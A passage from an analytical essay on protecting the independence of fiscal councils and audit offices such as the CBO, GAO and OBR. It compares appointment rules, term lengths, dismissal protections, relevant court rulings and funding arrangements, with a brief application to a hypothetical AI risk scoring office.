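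The process for choosing the GAO's head has also been slow. Bowsher retired in 1996, and more than a year passed before the commission got to work, according to Roll Call's *GAO chief’s pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025). Walker left in 2008, and Dodaro served as acting head for more than two years before he got the job. When Dodaro's own term ended in December 2025, he appointed his chief operating officer, Orice Brown, as acting head.

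In January 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* urged Republican senators to fill the vacant post while they still had a majority, and pointed to the new head's influence over the next 15 years. Republicans did little in public until they had lost the midterms, then moved very fast. Heckman (2026), in *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*, reported on 12 November that members of the commission had 24 hours to find candidates. The previous search had taken more than a year. Leading Democrats called the process a sham.

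Four days later President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, deputy director for management at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to lead the GAO. Krawzak (2026) noted in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* that the GAO had repeatedly accused the administration of illegally withholding money that Congress had approved. In September it had found Trump's cancellation of $810 million unlawful. Ueland's boss, the budget director Russell Vought, called the agency "hyper partisan". If the Senate confirmed Ueland, a senior official from an office the GAO scrutinizes would lead the GAO until late 2041.

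The procedure did little to constrain the nomination. The President usually picks from the commission's list, but the commission only recommends candidates. According to a Senate committee aide quoted in *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say* (Heckman, 2026), the nomination bypassed the bipartisan process altogether. The commission might not have stopped it anyway. Its ten members are the leaders of both parties in each chamber, the Speaker, the President pro tempore, and the senior members from each party on two oversight committees. When one party controls both chambers, as the Republicans did in 2026, it holds six of the ten seats.

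The Senate committee set the hearing for 19 November before anyone had announced a nominee. Ueland told senators "I'm not here as a plant" and said he had barely discussed his interest in the job with Vought (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026). On 1 December the committee voted 8 to 7 to send his nomination to the full Senate, on party lines according to the legal commentator Litman (2026).

Republicans raised the objections that slowed Ueland's nomination. John Curtis of Utah thought him too partisan for such a long and independent post, but Ueland later won him over by promising independence, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought's Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO's 'Independence'* (2026). Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, refused to let the Senate confirm Ueland in a single vote with other nominees, so Republican leaders left him out of the batch (Anderson, *GAO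 Watchdog*, 2026). As of 5 December, the full Senate had not voted on him, and his nomination lapses if it does not do so before the new Congress arrives in January.

So far, the obstacles have been a shortage of time and one senator who did not face re-election. Congress created the commission for this situation, but the commission had no power to insist on its own candidates. Like the Treasury, the appointing side let most of a year pass and then left little time for scrutiny, with the hearing taking place three days after the nomination.

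Reformers disagree about the remedy. In *One of the last remaining checks on presidential power is leaving office*, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington defended the existing combination of a bipartisan commission and a Senate vote. The group wrote this before the commission's role had shrunk to a day. The R Street Institute's *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process* favors removing the President from the process, with the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after Congress's buildings, as a model. Since 2023 a commission of 12 members of Congress has appointed the Architect directly by majority vote.

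Direct appointment by a congressional commission would stop a President from choosing his own auditor, but it would not stop a party that controls Congress from choosing one it favors. Under a simple majority rule, the six Republicans on the GAO's present commission could have appointed anyone they liked without a Senate vote. Direct appointment therefore needs a rule that some members of each party must agree, although such a rule would cause more vacancies.

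### Long terms and short ones

The strongest argument for a single long term, such as 15 years, is that the head stops depending on the people who made the appointment, because reappointment is not possible. The argument against it is that a bad choice lasts just as long. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, warned in *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland’s Nomination as GAO Head* (2026) of a risk to the GAO's independence "for the next 15 years".

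If one appointment in five produces a head who distorts the figures, and every head serves one full term, the length of the term does not change the average number of years under a bad head. Over 60 years, an office with four-year terms makes 15 appointments, of which three go wrong on average, giving 12 years under a bad head. An office with 15-year terms makes four appointments, of which 0.8 go wrong on average, which also gives 12 years.

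The length of the term does not change the average damage from bad heads, but it changes how that damage is spread over time. If each appointment has a 20 percent chance of producing a bad head, an office with 15-year terms has a 41 percent chance of getting through 60 years without one (0.8 to the fourth power), while an office with four-year terms has a chance of under 4 percent. But a bad head in the first office stays for 15 years, long enough for good staff to leave and for the public to stop trusting its reports.

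This calculation rests on a weak assumption that the risk stays at one in five whatever the length of the term. A longer term makes the post more valuable, so parties will fight harder and bend more rules to win it. The rush to install Ueland before January would have made much less sense if the post came open again in four years. If a 15-year term raised the risk of a bad appointment from one in five to one in four, the average time under a bad head would rise from 12 years to 15.

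Short renewable terms give the head a reason to please whoever decides on reappointment, so a good appointee may become cautious as the term runs out. The CBO is the clearest example, with four-year terms, no limit on reappointment and two party leaders who decide. The OBR has this problem only during a chair's first term. The sensible compromise looks like a single term of perhaps seven to ten years, which is long enough to outlast the government that made the appointment and short enough to limit the harm from a bad choice. None of the four offices has such a term. Canada comes closest on length, but its officer can be reappointed.

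An office can also lower the stakes of each appointment by having several heads. Replacing the OBR's chair changes one of the three people who sign off the forecast, whereas a new CBO director or Comptroller General takes over the whole office. Staggered terms are meant to add protection by spreading appointments over time, but five-year terms limit this because every seat comes up once in any five-year period. A government that lasts a full Parliament can therefore fill all three. With seven-year terms it would fill about two on average, and at least one member would usually not have been appointed by the ministers whose plans the office was scoring.

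## The case for protecting the head: limits on dismissal

A long term gives a head little security if a politician can end it at any time. Some people rank limits on dismissal above the rules on appointment. In their view, a head who can lose the job over an estimate will skew it by choosing convenient assumptions. A politician who can dismiss the head may influence every report, not just the choice of head.

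Members of Congress relied on this logic when they designed the post of Comptroller General, letting the President choose the officer but keeping the power of dismissal for themselves. One representative explained in 1919 that Congress would control the audit "not through the power of appointment, but through the power of removal". The remark appears in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), a Supreme Court ruling about the same post.

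A simple calculation helps to show when the threat of dismissal would work. Suppose an honest but unwelcome score raises the head's chance of dismissal by p, and a dismissed head would lose L. If the head shades the score instead, there is a chance d that somebody notices, and the head would then lose R. A head who cared only about these risks would shade the score whenever p × L was greater than d × R. If L is 100, R is 50 and d is 10 percent, the expected loss from shading is 5. The head would publish the honest score if it raised the chance of dismissal by 2 percentage points (an expected loss of 2) and shade it if the chance rose by 10 points (an expected loss of 10).

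Limits on dismissal make it less likely that the head will be fired for an unwelcome estimate. Publishing methods and data makes it more likely that an estimate shaded to please politicians will be detected, so transparency can provide some of the same protection against shading. Most heads also care about getting the answer right, which makes shading less likely whatever the rules are.

### The rules compared

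| Head | Who can dismiss | Grounds | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO director | Either House of Congress | None needed | Nobody |
| OBR chair and the two other committee members | Chancellor | Listed in the Act | Treasury Committee |
| Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer | The cabinet | Cause | Both Houses of Parliament |
| US Comptroller General | Congress | Listed in law | The President, unless two-thirds of each House override a veto |
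| US commissioner of labor statistics | The President | None needed | Nobody |

The CBO's director has the weakest protection of the three fiscal council heads. Under the dismissal clause in the U.S. Code, a party that controls only the House of Representatives could remove a director whom the Senate wanted to keep.

The UK's 2011 Act lists the grounds on which the Chancellor may dismiss a member of the OBR. Some are easy to check, such as bankruptcy or missing meetings for more than three months without permission. Others are open to argument, such as misconduct, breaking the terms of the appointment, or being "otherwise unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job. A hostile minister could call a chair unfit after a run of poor forecasts. The three leaders are also told in their appointment letters to avoid controversial political activity, according to HM Treasury's *Government response to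 the House of Commons Treasury Committee 4th Report* (2010), and a minister might try to stretch that to cover a blunt interview. The Treasury Committee is the main obstacle to such a dismissal.

The Committee's veto covers only the three people who run the office. The Chancellor can dismiss the OBR's part-time outside members on the same grounds without asking MPs, although those members report each year on the office's independence.

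Canada's budget officer holds office "during good behaviour" under the Parliament of Canada Act. The cabinet can remove the officer only for cause, and only after both Houses have voted to request it. A government with a majority in the Commons would still have to persuade the Senate.

### How Osborne changed his mind

The OBR was nearly set up without the Committee's veto over dismissal. In mid-July 2010 George Osborne, then Chancellor, suggested to the Treasury Committee that it should not have the power to sack the OBR's head, because this might undermine the post's independence. He reversed his position a week later. Phillips (2010) reported that Osborne wrote to the Committee's chair, Andrew Tyrie, on 20 July to say that nobody should lose the job at the "whim of the chancellor". The bill would let a Chancellor remove the chair only in "exceptional circumstances" and with the Committee's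 express agreement. Tyrie welcomed this as a "double lock".

The timing probably helped. Osborne had set up an interim OBR only two months earlier, and its independence was already in doubt after it released revised unemployment figures. Its chair, Sir Alan Budd, was leaving when his three-month contract ended in August, so the government was trying to recruit a new chair for an office with a shaky reputation. Budd told MPs on the morning of 20 July that neither the Chancellor nor the Committee should have sole authority over dismissal.

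Osborne's first worry was reasonable if he was thinking of a committee that could dismiss the chair on its own. MPs who disliked a forecast would then have been another source of pressure, as members of Congress are for the CBO. The double lock avoids this because the Committee can only block a dismissal that a Chancellor has proposed.

The Committee then asked for a veto over the OBR's other two leaders, and for careful drafting so that judges could not review its proceedings. In November 2010, HM Treasury agreed to a veto over the appointment and dismissal of all three. It based the wording on the law for the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the UK government's spending. The final Act is looser than Osborne's letter in one way. It does not mention exceptional circumstances, and it allows dismissal for being "unfit", a catch-all ground that covers much more than exceptional circumstances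 would.

No Chancellor has tried to dismiss one of the OBR's leaders, so nobody knows how well the double lock would work. If a Committee friendly to the Chancellor consented to a dismissal, it would at least have to do so in public, after hearing the Chancellor's reasons.

### Has Congress ever removed a CBO director?

Congress does not appear to have removed a CBO director. The Congressional Research Service recorded nine departures up to 2019. Seven directors left when their terms ended or some months afterwards, and two resigned early, Douglas Holtz-Eakin in 2005 and Peter Orszag in 2008. The tenth director, Swagel, is still in the post.

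No director has been removed in more than fifty years, which is good evidence that Congress does not routinely dismiss directors for reporting bad news, but weaker evidence that the power to remove them does no harm. Congress can also replace a director every four years without alleging misconduct, as the new majorities of 1995 and 2015 both did. And if directors had softened their scores to keep their jobs, neither House would have needed to remove them, so the record would look the same.

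In 1986, the Supreme Court rejected an argument by the Comptroller General's defenders that judges should not worry about Congress's power to dismiss him until Congress used it. The majority reasoned that officers who want to keep their jobs will try to please whoever can dismiss them, which creates a "here-and-now subservience" even if no dismissal ever happens.

But the justices were reasoning about incentives, and the CBO's history offers some evidence of actual behavior. Keith Hall's office published its damaging estimate of the Republican health care bill in 2017, when Republicans controlled both Houses, and he stayed until about five months after his term ended in 2019. Swagel kept his job after the $3.4 trillion score of 2025. In the calculation above, p seems to have been small for both men. One likely reason is that removal takes a vote, which would bring the unwelcome number back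 into the news. That protection is real but political, and it would not stop a majority that didn't mind the publicity.

### Why an officer of Congress cannot carry out the law

A case about a budget estimate settled that, in the United States, who can dismiss an officer also limits how the officer's numbers can be used.

In December 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which limited the deficit for each year and lowered the limit to zero by 1991. If the projected deficit exceeded the limit by more than a set amount, the act required automatic spending cuts. The directors of the CBO and the White House's OMB would each estimate the deficit and the cuts needed, then report jointly to the Comptroller General. He would review their figures and send his own to the President, who had to order exactly the cuts the Comptroller General specified. The cuts would take effect unless Congress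 acted first.

Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the Act, sued within hours of its signing. A union of federal employees sued too, because the Act had suspended cost-of-living increases for its members. The Supreme Court struck down the procedure by seven votes to two. Five justices signed the majority opinion, whose argument has four steps:

1. The Constitution gives the President the job of carrying out the laws. Congress may remove an officer who helps to do so only by impeachment, which requires serious wrongdoing.
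2. An officer obeys whoever has the power of dismissal. Once someone has the job, the majority reasoned, the people who made the appointment matter much less.
3. Congress could remove the Comptroller General by passing a joint resolution. It needed grounds such as "inefficiency" or "neglect of duty", but Congress would decide what those words meant and could apply them to almost any disagreement.
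4. The Act gave the Comptroller General part of the job of carrying out the law. He had to interpret it, judge the facts and set cuts that the President could not change.

It followed that Congress was carrying out the law through an officer it controlled, which the Constitution forbids.

Justice Byron White dissented, mainly from the third step. He pointed out that Congress could dismiss the Comptroller General only for cause and after a hearing, and he thought a court could probably review the dismissal. If the President vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of both Houses to override him, whereas removal by impeachment takes a simple majority in the House and two-thirds of the Senate. White therefore thought that removal by resolution would take more cooperation between the parties than impeachment. The majority answered that the Constitution's structure should not depend on a judge's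 view of how well an officer gets on with Congress.

White's argument described political practice better than the majority's did, since Congress has never removed a Comptroller General. But the majority's reading of the grounds for removal should still worry anyone who relies on removal for cause. A list of grounds protects the head of an office only if someone other than whoever is dismissing them decides whether the grounds apply.

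The justices refused to save the procedure by striking out Congress's power to dismiss the Comptroller General, because this might have left the Comptroller General under the President's control, and Congress would probably not have passed the Act on those terms. The Act's backup procedure took over, which required Congress to vote for the cuts and the President to sign them. In 1987 Congress gave the final say over the figures to OMB, whose director answers to the President, and kept the CBO's estimates as advice.

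The reasoning applies more strongly to the CBO, since one House alone can remove its director without any grounds. Congress can use the CBO's scores to inform its decisions and in its own rules, but the scores cannot trigger anything outside Congress.

### Trump v. Slaughter

For 90 years Congress could also create an independent office outside its own control, with power over private companies and leaders whom the President could dismiss only for cause. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

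In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities, though the law allowed him to remove them only for causes such as neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court suspended the order reinstating her while it considered the case.

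In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided six to three on 29 June, the Supreme Court overruled what was left of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, that other officials use it only on his behalf, and that he cannot answer for people he cannot dismiss. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues them in court. These are all executive powers, so the President may remove its commissioners at will.

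Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention dismissal apart from impeachment, and that the early debates were much less settled than the majority claimed. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that the President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

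The majority did not decide the status of some offices. It noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and it cited an earlier case that set apart powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress legislate. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), suggested that agencies of the legislative branch may therefore fall outside the ruling. That seems a fair guess, but the opinion does not mention them. The only body it names as possibly exempt for historical reasons is the Federal Reserve, the central bank.

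Even the protection of Federal Reserve governors from dismissal is uncertain. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, stay in her job while her lawsuit continues (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not given Cook a chance to argue her case.

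Slaughter's lawsuit also shows a practical weakness in removal-for-cause protection. The final ruling came fifteen months after her dismissal, and she was out of office for much of that time despite earlier rulings in her favor. Even if she had won the final ruling, the President would have had more than a year without her. The OBR's double lock applies before a dismissal, so the head stays in office during the dispute.

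### Two dismissals in 2025

Two officials whose main job was to provide information also lost their posts in 2025, and neither had protection that a court would clearly enforce.

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the US economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that she had rigged the figures. She had a four-year term, but the law lets the President end it early. Supporters of limits on dismissal most fear this kind of firing, where the head of an office loses the job over its figures.

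The numbers stayed weak after the dismissal. The next report, issued in September under an acting commissioner from the bureau's own staff, showed only 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June from a small gain to a small loss. The commissioner has little room to bias a jobs figure, because career staff calculate it from surveys by a fixed method. The head of an office that estimates the effect of a new law has more room, because those estimates depend on assumptions that can't be taken from a survey. The case therefore shows that a fixed method can protect an office's figures for at least a month after its head is dismissed, but not that a budget score would be as safe. The dismissal may also influence how the next commissioner acts.

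On 8 May 2025 the White House dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, by email, more than a year before her ten-year term was due to end. The Library serves Congress and includes the Congressional Research Service, but the President appoints the Librarian, and the law does not say who may dismiss one. American courts have long held that the power to appoint an officer includes the power to remove that officer, unless a statute provides otherwise. Working for Congress therefore did not protect Hayden from dismissal by the President, who has no role in appointing the director of the CBO.

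Two days later the President also fired Shira Perlmutter, who led the Library's Copyright Office. The office had just published a report on whether AI companies may train their systems on copyrighted work without permission, though the timing does not prove that the report was the cause. Perlmutter sued, and in September 2025 a divided appeals court allowed her to return while her case continued. Judge Florence Pan compared firing an official who advises Congress to a President firing a judge's law clerk. The court ruled before *Slaughter*, so its decision is not a safe precedent for other advisers.

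### An office that advises or an office that acts

Under these rulings, Congress can create an office in the legislative branch whose head the President cannot fire, as long as the office only advises. It can also create an executive office with power over private companies, but the President may then fire its head for any reason.

An AI risk scoring office would face this choice too. If a law barred developers from releasing any system that an office under Congress scored above some risk threshold, it would closely resemble the 1985 Act, in which an estimate by an officer of Congress set off automatic spending cuts. Courts would probably strike down such a law for the same reason. An executive office could have the power to block a release, but a President who wanted the system on the market could replace the person who does the scoring.

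The arrangement Congress adopted in 1987 suggests a way to divide the work. An office under Congress could publish the score, and an executive agency could decide what to do about it. The President would control the decision but not the score, and the public could see when the decision departed from the score. The drawback is that the office could not itself make anybody act.

It would be harder to give an executive office the UK's double lock. In 1926 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before the President could fire a postmaster, and the justices relied on that decision in *Slaughter*. A veto for a committee of Congress would face the same objection. The Congressional Research Service lists procedural rules that commissions with several members could use instead, such as a quorum or a supermajority that requires votes from both parties. These rules would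 stop a President from using an office after removing his opponents from it. But they would not keep the office working, and a President who dislikes its scores may be happy if it cannot publish any.

Congress could better protect the CBO's director by amending the statute to require specific grounds and the agreement of both Houses for dismissal. Neither *Bowsher* nor *Slaughter* seems to prevent this, since the director does not carry out the law. When different parties controlled the two chambers, Congress could then dismiss a director only if both parties agreed.

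### The resignation of Richard Hughes

The OBR's double lock has never stopped a dismissal, and one departure has already happened that it did not cover. On 26 November 2025, Budget day, outsiders opened the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* on its website about half an hour before Rachel Reeves presented the Budget. The OBR blamed a technical misconfiguration that had left the document without proper protection. Brown reports in *Leaked Budget document viewed almost 25,000 times ahead of speech* that people downloaded it at least 24,701 times before she began.

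Hughes apologised to the Treasury Committee the same day in his *Letter from Richard Hughes to Dame Meg Hillier MP* (2025) and announced an investigation under Baroness Hogg, who chaired the board of outside members. Her report, published on 1 December, described the error as the "worst failure" in the OBR's 15-year history and heavily damaging to its reputation, according to PoliticsHome's *Budget Leak Was Worst Error In The OBR's History, Says Investigation*. Hughes resigned that day, saying he took full responsibility and wanted to help the office recover quickly, according to RNZ's *Head of UK budget watchdog quits after early release* (2025).

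People disagree about how freely Hughes chose to resign. Westminster Brief's *OBR* records a minister telling the House of Commons that it "was a matter for Mr Hughes". City AM's *OBR chair Richard Hughes resigns after leak ‘inflicted heavy damage’ on watchdog* reported that he had faced pressure from the government since the leak. Both accounts can be true. The OBR had made a serious mistake on the most sensitive day of its year, and the heads of many organisations would have resigned over it without any pressure.

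The 2011 Act does not distinguish a forced resignation from a voluntary one. A member of the OBR may resign by writing to the Chancellor, and the Treasury Committee has no say. If Reeves had wanted to dismiss Hughes, she would have had to argue that he was unfit or had broken his terms, and then persuade the Committee. His resignation made this unnecessary. A future Chancellor who wanted to remove an awkward chair could wait for a genuine mistake and then make clear in private that the chair had lost the government's confidence. If the chair resigned, the Committee could not veto it.

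No law can sensibly stop people from resigning, but Parliament could require a departing leader of the OBR to explain the decision to the Committee in person, so that MPs could ask who had spoken to the leader about it beforehand. Hughes went some way towards this by addressing his resignation letter to the Committee's chair as well as to the Chancellor, although the Act required him to notify only the Chancellor.

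## The case for protected funding

A government that cannot dismiss the head of a fiscal council, or wants to avoid the headlines, can cut the council's budget instead. Some people regard this as the quietest way to punish an unwelcome score, so they rank protected funding above the rules on appointment and dismissal. A budget cut draws fewer questions than a dismissal because budgets change for many reasons, and a minister can always say that everybody has to save.

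A hostile majority in Congress can shrink the CBO without voting for a cut. The office had 274 staff in March 2026. If Congress froze its budget while the cost of each employee rose by 3 percent a year, it could afford only about 236 people after five years (274 divided by 1.03 five times), a loss of 38 posts. The office would probably keep publishing its best-known reports and drop optional work, and few outsiders would notice the missing studies.

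Limits on dismissal do not help here. A director who feels personally safe may still shade a score to protect the staff.

Fiscal councils cost so little that saving money is rarely the reason for a cut aimed at one. The bill that funds Congress and its agencies makes up about 0.4 percent of the spending that Congress votes on each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026), and the CBO gets about 1 percent of that bill. Halving the CBO's budget would save roughly $37 million. But a small office can also lose funding in general cuts unrelated to its reports, so the motive for a cut is hard to prove.

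### How many councils have protection

Caldera Sánchez and colleagues, using OECD data from 2021, found that the law guaranteed multi-year funding for only 14 percent of fiscal councils, or about six of the 41 in the dataset. A separate budget line was guaranteed for 54 percent, and 41 percent had full freedom to recruit staff within their budget.

Multi-year funding delays a cut, a separate budget line lets outsiders see it, and freedom to recruit stops a ministry from blocking posts that the council has the money to fill. A council with only one of these protections is still fairly easy to put under pressure. The shares may have risen since 2021, because the 2024 directive requires EU members to give their councils "adequate and stable" resources, though that wording does not require any of the three protections.

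### Four ways to pay a council

| | CBO | OBR | Irish Fiscal Advisory Council | Spain's AIReF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest known budget | $74.8 million (2026) | £6.4 million a year until March 2028 | About $0.8 million (2021) | About $8.7 million (2020) |
| Source of the money | Yearly vote of Congress | The Treasury's budget | Central state fund, under a 2012 law | Mostly fees from public bodies |
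| Who could squeeze it | Congress | The Treasury | Parliament, by changing the law | Finance Ministry, by refusing new posts |
| How fast | Next fiscal year | Next review of the Treasury's own budget | As long as a new law takes | Next time the council wants a post |
| How visibly | One line in a large bill | A separate line in the Treasury's spending request | Very visibly | Hardly at all |

The CBO depends on Congress, whose bills it scores, for its funding each year. The President cannot interfere much, because US law requires him to include the legislative branch's budget requests in his budget unchanged. Congress can change them. In March 2025 it carried over the previous year's funding for most of the legislative branch, which left the CBO with about $70 million. Swagel asked for $75.8 million for 2026, and the office received $74.8 million.

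The CBO is shrinking even though its budget rose by nearly 7 percent. In the fall of 2025 an intruder got into some of its emails, and the office now expects to commit more than $7.1 million to cybersecurity in 2026. Congress gave it $2.75 million more for this than it had originally requested, but $1 million less in total, which left $3.75 million less than requested for everything else. Swagel told Congress that funding for other purposes would be flat and that the staff would have to fall from 274 to about 268 to cover higher pay. Nobody in Congress seems to have intended this, but an unfriendly majority could deliberately shrink the office in the same way while increasing its total budget.

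Yearly funding can also stop. Congress passed none of its regular spending bills before fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025, and many activities of the legislative agencies shut down until 12 November. A year later the House passed a temporary measure to avoid another shutdown (Heckman 2026, *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*). These gaps affect the whole government and are not aimed at the CBO, but they make it hard for an office to plan its hiring.

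The OBR has a multi-year budget, but the money comes from the department whose plans it checks. The Treasury has set the budget at £6,372,000 for each of the three years from 2025-26 to 2027-28, according to the OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). Their framework agreement, published by HM Treasury (2011) and last updated in 2019, gave the OBR its own line in the Treasury's yearly spending request to Parliament and let it send MPs its own memorandum alongside. A cut would therefore be easy to find, and the OBR could explain its effects. But the agreement has no legal force, and it allowed the Treasury to reopen the OBR's budget whenever the Treasury's own spending came under review. The Treasury also approves the overall terms for staff pay.

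An external review in February 2025 recommended a rolling budget that always reaches at least three years ahead. The OBR considers that its present settlement meets this recommendation, but that is a generous reading, because a fixed settlement covers less time ahead each year. Under a rolling budget, the Treasury would add a new final year every year, so a Chancellor angry about this autumn's forecast could only cut money that the OBR would spend about three years later. Under the present settlement, the OBR has no agreed budget after March 2028. The Treasury will have to decide the next one before then, when unwelcome forecasts like October's will still be recent.

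Ireland has gone furthest in taking the funding decision away from ministers. The Fiscal Responsibility Act 2012 sets the council's budget, and the money comes straight from the state's central fund rather than from a ministry's allocation. The Act also lets the council hire as many staff as it can pay, on terms it sets itself. A government that wanted to punish the council by cutting its budget would have to bring a bill to parliament and defend it there. With a solid majority it could still pass the bill, but it could not present the cut as routine.

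Spain's fee system is unique among the OECD's councils. It means AIReF does not depend on the Finance Ministry for most of its income, but the ministry's control over new posts remains the weak point. AIReF has worked around this by hiring outside consultants and borrowing staff from other national institutions. This works, but it leaves AIReF relying on people who will go back to other employers. An AI risk scoring office that charged developers a fee would face the same difficulty if a ministry controlled its posts.

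### Cases where politicians used the money

The clearest attempt to punish the CBO through its budget failed badly. In July 2017, two months after the office's damaging estimate of the House Republicans' health care bill, Republican members proposed two cuts. Scott Perry of Pennsylvania wanted to cut its funding by 50.4 percent, a figure he chose to match the gap between the number of people the CBO had expected to gain insurance under the 2010 health care law and the number who did. Morgan Griffith of Virginia wanted to abolish the 89 jobs in the unit that scores bills.

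The Hill's *CBO survives two House amendments targeting funding* reported that the senior members of both parties on the Budget Committee and the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee opposed the cuts. The House rejected Perry's proposal by 314 votes to 107 and Griffith's by 309 to 116, according to The Washington Times (2017).

Both sides of this debate can use the result. The open attempt to halve the CBO's budget lost by about three to one, in a chamber controlled by the party that disliked its score. But a quarter of the members who voted supported this cut to the office that scores their bills, and the CBO would have had no legal protection if that share had grown.

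The CBO did not lose funding over its $3.4 trillion score of 2025 either. That summer, House Republicans passed a funding bill that raised the CBO's budget while cutting the legislative branch by 5.3 percent overall, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate appropriators reject House cuts to congressional funding for Capitol Hill operations*.

The GAO, which had been accusing the administration of illegally withholding money, fared worse. The House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027* would have given it $611.9 million, $200 million (about a quarter) less than in 2026. In May 2026 the committee voted 33 to 27 against giving it more. The same bill would have barred the GAO from suing over withheld money unless both Houses first agreed, and the committee voted 34 to 28 to keep that clause. The majority did not have to say that the cut was a punishment,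 and a court could not have found that it was.

The cut now looks unlikely. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, reported on 13 November that a new bill would instead raise the GAO's funding by nearly 6 percent, roughly what the agency had asked for. But for six months its managers had to plan for possibly losing a quarter of their funding, and that uncertainty alone could put off recruits.

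Kevin Page became Canada's first Parliamentary Budget Officer in 2008 and soon published an unwelcome estimate of the cost of the war in Afghanistan. The Library of Parliament, which then set his office's budget, gave him about C$1.8 million for 2009–10, roughly a third less than planned. The office got the money back after a parliamentary committee took up the dispute. Because the cut came through the Library, it looked like a matter of internal management, and no minister had to defend it. A 2017 reform separated the office from the Library, and by 2021 it had a budget of about US$5.1 million and 42 people.

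In Sweden, the pressure on the fiscal council seems to have gone no further than a threat. The council, founded in 2007, came into conflict with the government but kept operating, and in 2020 it had about $900,000 and five staff. Threats are harder to study than cuts, because the accounts would look the same whether or not the council had toned down a report to save its budget.

These cases give protected funding only moderate support. Politicians do try to cut councils' funding, but in the North American cases other politicians stopped them or reversed the decision. The CBO has kept its reputation through fifty years of annual funding votes. A small, young council with few allies in parliament is probably in much greater danger, and few people outside the country would hear about a cut to its budget.

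### Does guaranteed money weaken accountability?

Critics of guaranteed funding point out that parliaments control public spending by voting on it. An office that gets its money whatever it does could become slow, wasteful or careless, and would be hard to correct. Perry and Griffith made a crude version of this argument, that an office should lose funding if it keeps getting its estimates wrong.

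Cutting the staff is unlikely to improve the CBO's estimates, though. And the CBO overestimated the number of newly insured people partly because the Supreme Court later struck down a requirement for states to expand public insurance. Diane Black, the Republican who chaired the House Budget Committee, had a more sensible response. She opposed Griffith's plan and promised hearings on improving the CBO's models.

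A parliament can control how an office spends its money without setting the amount each year. The OECD principles recommend that councils be accountable to the legislature, for example through parliamentary scrutiny of their budgets and questioning of their leaders. The Comptroller and Auditor General audits the OBR's accounts, parliamentary committees question its leaders, and outside experts must review its work at least every five years. None of these checks depends on the Chancellor being able to cut the OBR's budget after a gloomy forecast.

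The critics are right that yearly votes let legislators respond quickly to new needs. Congress found extra money for the CBO's cybersecurity within months of the intrusion. The hearings also give the office a regular chance to complain, as Swagel did when he reported the loss of student loan data. A multi-year settlement needs some way to increase in an emergency. The 2011 agreement between the Treasury and the OBR let the OBR ask for a review of its budget if it made a business case. A better rule would let the amount rise at the office's request but never fall before the settlement ends.

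### When the guaranteed sum is too small

A guaranteed budget can still be too small, and a finance ministry may be happy to guarantee too little. The OBR's annual budget of £6,372,000 is flat in cash terms. If prices rise by 2.5 percent a year, the 2027-28 budget will buy about £300,000 less than the 2025-26 budget did, a real-terms cut of nearly 5 percent built into the settlement. At the same rate, a sum fixed in law with no link to prices would lose more than a fifth of its value in ten years.

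The OBR spent only £5.99 million in 2025-26, so it was not short of cash that year. Its chair's post was empty for the last four months, which may partly explain the low spending. But the board members who investigated the early release of its Budget forecast believe it will need to spend more on digital security.

The leak also shows how a lack of money can reduce an office's independence even when nobody is hostile to it. The OBR's founders thought it needed a website separate from the government's to demonstrate and secure its independence. After the leak, the board members concluded that a small organisation could not efficiently pay for defences as sophisticated as the attacks. The OBR published its March 2026 forecast on the government's website, and the Treasury handled the release under an agreed protocol. The office also buys its IT, payroll, accounting and personnel services from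 the Treasury, because that is cheaper than employing its own staff. These are sensible ways to save money, but each gives the Treasury more practical leverage over the office.

Chile's council has the more common problem of duties that outgrow its budget. It became independent in 2019, and in 2020 it had three staff and a budget of about $390,000. By 2023 it had six full-time staff and about $800,000. Congress still asks it to estimate the cost of policies, but it has neither the people nor the information to do so. Some important questions about the public finances have gone unexamined because the council had no capacity left. A government could keep a council weak in the same way, by giving it many duties and a small budget, even if that budget were secure.

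Nobody has worked out what an adequate budget is, so the best available safeguard is to let the office say publicly what its money does not cover. Swagel did this in his budget request for 2027, which listed the 17 posts the money would pay for, including six that the CBO had been unable to refill and four for analysts of defense and benefits for low-income people. If Congress refuses the money, anyone can read which work the office will have to do with fewer people.

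## The case for giving no policy advice

Rules on terms of office, dismissal and funding protect a fiscal council, but some people think its best protection is its own refusal to recommend policies. It estimates what policies would do and leaves the choice to politicians. Supporters of this no-recommendations norm argue that an office that never takes a side is harder to call partisan.

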